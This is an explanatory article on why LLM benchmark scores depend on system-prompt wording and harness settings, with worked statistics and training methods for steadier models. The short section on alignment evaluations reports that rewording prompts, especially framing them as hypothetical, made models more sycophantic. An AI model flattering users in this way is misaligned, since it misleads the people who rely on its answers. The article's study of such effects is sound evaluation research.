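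| Reported lead | Chance that it reverses |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 31% |
| 1 point | 16% |
| 2 points | 2% |
| 3 points | 0.1% |

The half-point figure probably comes from a sample of 285 questions, so the risk should be lower on the full benchmark. The table covers only the wording of the system prompt. The choice of questions also adds error, as does random sampling if the models write out their answers.

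It also assumes that the wording adds nothing a model might act on. The persona in *Brittlebench* could erase a lead of nearly 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B over Qwen3-8B, so even some large leads may not survive such a change.

A model's score is less robust than its lead over another model in one respect, because an effect shared by all models changes every score but cancels out of the difference between two models. For example, the typos in *Brittlebench* would make every model's reported score about 8 points too high for users who type carelessly, but would barely change the leads.

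### Which score applies to a deployed model?

A developer who reads a benchmark score wants to know how a model will do under their own system prompt, which is almost never the one used in the test. That result depends on both the effect the prompt has across models and the effect particular to that model. A short neutral prompt probably changes little. A persona is riskier, because a developer could not have predicted from the ordinary scores of the five models Hu and colleagues tested which would lose most. If the software also needs a fixed format, a new prompt can reduce a score to zero, as it did for Khedar and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

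A frontier model provides a recent case of one model with two valid scores, although the cause was the harness and not a preamble. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The benchmark's operator, a nonprofit foundation, reported two sets of results in September 2026, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are the scores at four levels of reasoning effort, in per cent:

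| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points at max effort to 81 points at low effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much. In July, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both settings change what the model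 can remember, whereas an irrelevant sentence lowers accuracy even though the model still has the same useful information.

The two harnesses suit different claims. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same interface, which is the right basis for claiming that one model leads another. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends comparing models with its preferred settings because they match how people use its products. That choice benefits OpenAI, but the resulting scores are a better guide for developers who will use those settings. The 62.7% score is a better estimate for developers who send the model only its own notes.

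Comparing models' scores from different harnesses gives a misleading gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

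### What leaderboards disclose

Both leaderboards publish enough detail to catch an error like that. ARC Prize releases its testing code and each model's configuration, and labels every ARC-AGI-3 result with its harness. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two conditions beside the scores. When the benchmark launched, the news site The Decoder reported that the official leaderboard used an identical system prompt for all models.

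Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by a weighted average of nine tests, also gives every model the same prompts. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the full system prompt for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of that average. The prompt sets a limit of 500 steps and instructs the model to submit its files by calling a "finish" tool. Work submitted any other way gets no credit, so the score partly measures whether the model follows this prompt.

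A related problem arises when a company reports its own result. The introduction to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score without naming the harness. A reader who sees only the introduction cannot tell which of the two scores to compare with another model's.

Disclosure lets outsiders reproduce a score, but not see how much it would change under another prompt. ARC Prize reports a single run for each result. Artificial Analysis repeats some tests up to five times and averages the results, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs. Because the repeats all use the same prompt, a score can have a small margin of error from sampling while the effect of the prompt's wording remains unknown.

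### Alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended, such as whether it is honest and whether it flatters the user (sycophancy). Their scores also seem to depend on wording, but the evidence is limited. In a small exploratory test of 14 models in 2026, rewording the user's message changed the sycophancy scores of almost all models more than repeating the same message did. The effect was less clear for honesty and for attempts at persuasion. The scores of more capable models were not consistently more stable, and changing the tone or framing did not consistently affect scores more than changing the format.

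One variation, presenting a situation as hypothetical, did have a consistent effect. It made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. With 26 variations and three evaluations, one result could easily stand out by chance. The test also used only two or three basic questions per evaluation. It did not vary the system prompt, which is a serious gap because many alignment evaluations put the instructions that shape a model's behaviour in the system prompt.

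## How should scores be measured, and can fragility be reduced?

A tester can measure fragility by giving each model the same questions with no preamble, with several wordings of the preamble, and with a neutral passage of the same length. An average over several wordings is a better basis for comparing models than a score from one wording, but it is much better only when wording strongly affects scores. Training can also make answers more consistent. The best-documented method roughly halved the variation in two models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, but gave no such advantage in two 8-billion-parameter models, the only models in the study near the mid-tier range.

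### Testing one preamble on several models

Suppose a developer wants to know whether "You are an experienced historian" changes the accuracy of five models. Each model answers the same questions under four conditions, with the date fixed and reported.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No preamble | Gives the starting accuracy |
| No preamble, second run | Shows how many answers change by chance |
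| The preamble in about ten wordings | Shows the effect of the role and how much it depends on phrasing |
| Neutral text of equal length | Shows the effect of adding any text at all |

If the persona lowers the score by 8 points and an equally long passage about the weather lowers it by 6, the role itself probably explains only about 2 of those 8 points. The tester also needs to check the text each model receives, since some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the developer supplies none.

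The ten wordings have to mean the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant, so a version that adds "Think step by step" is a separate condition rather than another wording.

The second run without a preamble is a null test, a comparison with no true effect to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one to check a method for detecting changes in how a model tends to behave. If repeating the baseline changes 60 answers in 1,000 and adding the preamble changes 65, the preamble probably has very little effect.

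When models write out their answers, each condition needs several runs. Setting the temperature (the randomness of word choice) to zero would make the answers repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the model will be used that way. In his example, a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Temperature zero turns each chance into a certain success or failure, which makes the score's variance three times the minimum that repeated sampling could reach. Averaging repeated answers is safer. In the same example, averaging two answers per question reduces the variance by a third and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

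For every question and condition, the tester records whether the reply was right, wrong or unparseable, and can then count flips and unparseable replies separately.

### McNemar's test on 90 losses and 10 gains

In the invented example at the start, a preamble made Model B lose 90 right answers and gain 10 on a set of 1,000 questions. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It ignores the 900 questions whose result stayed the same. If the preamble had no overall effect, each of the 100 flips would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

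(losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (90 − 10)² / 100 = 64

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The probability of getting a split at least as uneven as 90 to 10 by chance, calculated exactly, is about 3 in 10¹⁷.

Model A lost 20 answers and gained 20, so its statistic is zero. The test detects a net change in accuracy, not instability, so the tester also has to report flips.

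The same counts give a margin of error for the swing. Model B's swing of −8 points has a standard error of √(100 − 80²/1,000)/1,000, or 0.97 points, so the 95% interval runs from −9.9 to −6.1. Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would more than double the standard error, to 2.1 points.

Model A's measured swing is zero, with a standard error of 0.63 points and an interval of ±1.2 points. This shows that the preamble shifts the model's accuracy by less than 2 points, but doesn't rule out a shift of 1 point. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets such bounds before the test, which stops a researcher from presenting a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

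To test whether the two models differ, the tester compares their swings directly. The swings here are 8 points apart. If the two models' flips are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 1.2 points, so the difference is clear.

McNemar's test works for one wording and one run. Testing five models with ten wordings each would take 50 tests, of which two or three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A better approach is to average each question's scores over all wordings and runs, subtract the baseline average for the same question, and calculate the standard error from these differences. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library for question-by-question comparisons like this.

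### Why more questions cannot remove the effect of wording

A comparison between two models has at least two sources of error, the choice of questions and the choice of prompt. Suppose both models score about 80% on 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gives each score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points, which is a variance of 1.6. Suppose also that each model's own reaction to the wording has a standard deviation of 2 points, a variance of 4. Any effect that the models share cancels out if both receive the same prompts. If all these errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the models is

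with one prompt: √(1.6 + 1.6 + 4 + 4) = √11.2 ≈ 3.3 points

with ten prompts: √(1.6 + 1.6 + 4/10 + 4/10) = √4 = 2.0 points

A 5-point lead would therefore be within the margin of error with one prompt (±6.6 points) but outside it with ten (±3.9).

Adding questions reduces only the two terms of 1.6. With 10,000 questions and one prompt, each falls to 0.16, but the standard error is still 2.9 points. With unlimited questions, it would be √8, or about 2.8 points. Running 1,000 questions with ten prompts takes as many model calls as running 10,000 with one, and gives a smaller standard error.

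Pairing also reduces the question part. Two models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and affects the difference less. In Miller's formula,

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

where the correlation is between the two models' scores on individual questions. If it is 0.5, the question part falls from 3.2 to 1.6. The table shows the standard error of the difference in each case, in points.

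| | One prompt | Ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, unpaired | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 questions, paired (correlation 0.5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 questions, unpaired | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited questions | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Pairing reduces the error by almost a quarter with ten prompts but barely helps with one, because most of the error then comes from the prompt's wording.

Treating ten prompts on 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent answers would wrongly give a standard error of 0.6 points instead of 2.0. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) warns that such pooling generally understates the uncertainty and limits the conclusion to the questions and prompts tested. Messing found that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as the number of questions grows, because they narrow while the error from other choices stays the same.

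### When extra wordings are worth the cost

The example assumes a standard deviation of 2 points, but Llama 3.1 8B's is typically half a point on MMLU. With half a point, the standard error in the example would be 1.9 points with one prompt and 1.8 with ten, so ten times as many calls would barely reduce it. Using those calls for more questions instead would reduce it to 0.9 points.

Messing's own test on MMLU supports the smaller figure. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. These shares depend on the size of the test, though, and Messing's pool seems to have had only 200 questions. The full MMLU is 70 times as large, which would shrink the variance from questions to about 1% of the original total. Wording could then matter more than the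 choice of questions.

Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance comes from before spending the rest of the budget. On MMLU, this meant using every available question before adding wordings. At larger budgets, the error was about half that of a test with one wording. In a safety benchmark graded by language models, however, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, so extra judges were a better use of the budget.

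A tester can use ten wordings without making ten times as many calls. In the worked comparison, the tester could divide the 1,000 questions evenly among the ten wordings and ask each question once. The standard error would still be about 2.0 points if both models received the same wording for each question. However, the tester could not count flips, because each question would appear with only one wording.

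PromptEval (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) predicts a model's scores across many prompts from a fraction of the answers, by estimating how hard each question is and how much each prompt helps (*Measured or Real?*, 2026). *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs.

### Mean, worst case or the prompt in use

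*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) argued for evaluating models with many prompts, at a time when most benchmarks had a single instruction per task. The study covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with an average of about 200 instruction paraphrases for each task that was paraphrased automatically. These paraphrases changed the task instruction, not a separate system prompt. Kendall's W, which measures how consistent the ranking of models is across prompts, was only 0.27 to 0.54 on 10 simple language tasks and 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

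These models are now old, and the scoring on many tasks required an exact match with the reference answer, so some of the instability probably came from answer format. The more lasting contribution is the argument that different users need different summaries of the results. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed three:

- The maximum, for a developer who can choose the best prompt for one application.
- The average, for a company that presents a new model.
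- A combined score, for products where users write their own prompts. It equals the maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)).

For example, Falcon 7B found rhyming words with 74% accuracy under its best prompt and 17% on average. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted all three measures.

The maximum is the easiest to misuse. If random sampling gives each score a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will look, on average, 1.5 points better than it is. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes between evaluations, especially when the evaluation budget is small. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it.

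The worst case is biased in the opposite direction. Both the worst case and the spread are still useful if a failure would be serious, provided that the report gives the number of prompts and the range of wordings. For a public comparison of models, the most defensible summary is the mean, reported with its standard error and the spread. A developer who has already chosen a system prompt needs the score under that prompt. The average over other prompts matters only if the developer is likely to change it.

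Messing writes that NIST AI 800-3, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. A score for one system prompt differs in the same way from a score for system prompts in general, and a margin of error is meaningful only if the tester states which score it describes.

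### Combining the training signals from several wordings

Better measurement does not make a model steadier. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, tried to make models steadier during training. The simplest approach is to train on several wordings of each example, but different wordings can require conflicting changes to the model. At each step, training calculates how every parameter should change to improve the answers. When Sadrieh calculated these changes separately for each wording in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two wordings gave changes in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the changes across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

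Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models, but it merges the changes that different wordings call for while a single model trains. It has three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes to see which direction has more weight.
3. Average only the changes in that direction.

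Suppose three wordings give changes of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.3 for one parameter. Their ordinary average is +0.2. Prompt-TIES drops the −0.3 and averages the other two to get +0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops 20% of the changes at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and new wordings. The main measure was the variance in a question's ROUGE-L score across wordings, averaged over questions that the model could answer under at least one wording. This restriction prevents a model that always fails from appearing perfectly consistent.

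On Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both methods roughly halved this variance, to about 0.06. If scores could only be 0 or 1, a question that a model answers correctly under 15 of 16 wordings would have this variance. Both methods lowered the Llama model's accuracy somewhat and raised the Qwen model's.

The advantage disappeared on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh attributes this to how the models were trained. All the parameters of the small models were trained, but the larger models were trained with LoRA, which saves computing power by training only a small set of added parameters. This explanation is plausible, but model size and the use of LoRA changed together, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a mid-tier model if all its parameters were trained.

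Even in the small models, individual answers became steadier but overall scores hardly did. Sadrieh calculates that, on average, 54% of the gap between a question's best and worst wording came from wordings that suited some questions and not others. Prompt-TIES reduced this kind of variation, which largely averages out over a dataset, but did little for wordings that lowered accuracy on most questions. Prompt-TIES can also make a model consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined six especially unstable examples. In four, the trained model gave the same answer under every wording, and one of those four answers was wrong.

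The method keeps a separate set of changes in memory for each wording, so ten wordings need ten times the usual space for these changes, though it can be split across several processors. Training on multiple wordings also takes more steps than training on one. A single run took six to ten hours, using one high-end graphics processor for the small models and four for the larger ones.

An option that needs fewer resources is to mix several wordings at random and train as usual. This gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, including Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh also found that adding wordings tended to make the two small models steadier, though each addition helped less. PPCL penalises a model for giving different probabilities to the same answer under different wordings. It had the best results on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but did worse on both Qwen models than ordinary training on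 one wording. No method removed the problem. The average gap between the best and worst wording was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

These experiments varied task instructions, not system prompts, and started from base models with no earlier instruction tuning. Most commercial models also go through reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or undo the effect.

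### Training on varied system prompts

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes training that targets system prompts, which the company calls preambles. The model has 111 billion parameters, which puts it above the mid-tier range. Cohere generated a diverse set of preambles and attached them to training prompts. Typical instructions were to reply in French, to use JSON (a structured data format) or to avoid a particular word. The preambles then influenced which replies counted as good, both when the model learned from example replies and when it learned from comparisons between better and worse ones.

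Cohere says it trained Command A with varied preambles to make it robust to a wide range of instructions, but its account of the training includes no measurement of the effect on accuracy swings. Measuring this would require training a second copy of the model without the varied preambles and testing both copies on the same questions, with and without irrelevant text. Command A scored 90.9% on IFEval, but that benchmark tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, not whether its accuracy changes with the system prompt.

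"Robustness" here means that the model still obeys unfamiliar instructions. A model that learned to act on every preamble could improve at this while becoming more fragile in the sense used elsewhere. Training might prevent this by including examples with irrelevant preambles, where the correct reply is the same as it would be without the preamble. Cohere mentions no such examples.

### Should a model be insensitive to its system prompt?

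A model that ignored its system prompt would have a swing of zero and no flips, and would be useless to a developer who needs replies in French. Zero sensitivity is therefore the wrong aim. The desired response depends on the change:

| Change to the system prompt | Desired response |
|---|---|
| A new date or a neutral sentence | The same answers, unless a question depends on the date |
| The same instruction in other words | The same answers |
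| An instruction to reply in French or JSON | A new form, with the same facts |
| An instruction to refuse medical questions | Refusals on those questions, and a lower score |
| A persona, such as a historian | A different style, with the same facts |
| A persona that makes frequent mistakes | Disputed |

This objection does not apply to most of the shifts that researchers have measured, because changing the date or calling the model a historian is not a request for a different answer to a chemistry question. But it does mean a test needs two scores, one for how well a model follows relevant instructions and one for how little its correct answers change when instructions are irrelevant or reworded. A model that ignored every instruction would do well on the second score but fail the first.

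Reducing a model's unwanted responses to its prompt can also reduce the useful ones. In *PersistBench*, an instruction that reduced the misuse of stored memories also reduced their helpful use. Training a model to respond consistently to paraphrases carries a similar risk, because it may learn to ignore differences in wording that matter. For example, "Answer only if you are certain" and "Answer even if you are uncertain" share most of their words but call for different behaviour. If the training data wrongly treated them as equivalent, the model would learn to ignore which one the developer had written.

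There is no agreement on how a model should respond when a prompt tells it to play someone who makes mistakes. A developer building a classroom simulation would welcome Gemini 1.5 Pro's steep drop in accuracy under the careless-student prompt in *Promptception*, while one who wants correct answers in a student's voice would prefer InternVL2.5-8B's steady score. Whether either response counts as a failure depends on what the prompt is meant to do, which the tester has to decide before the test.
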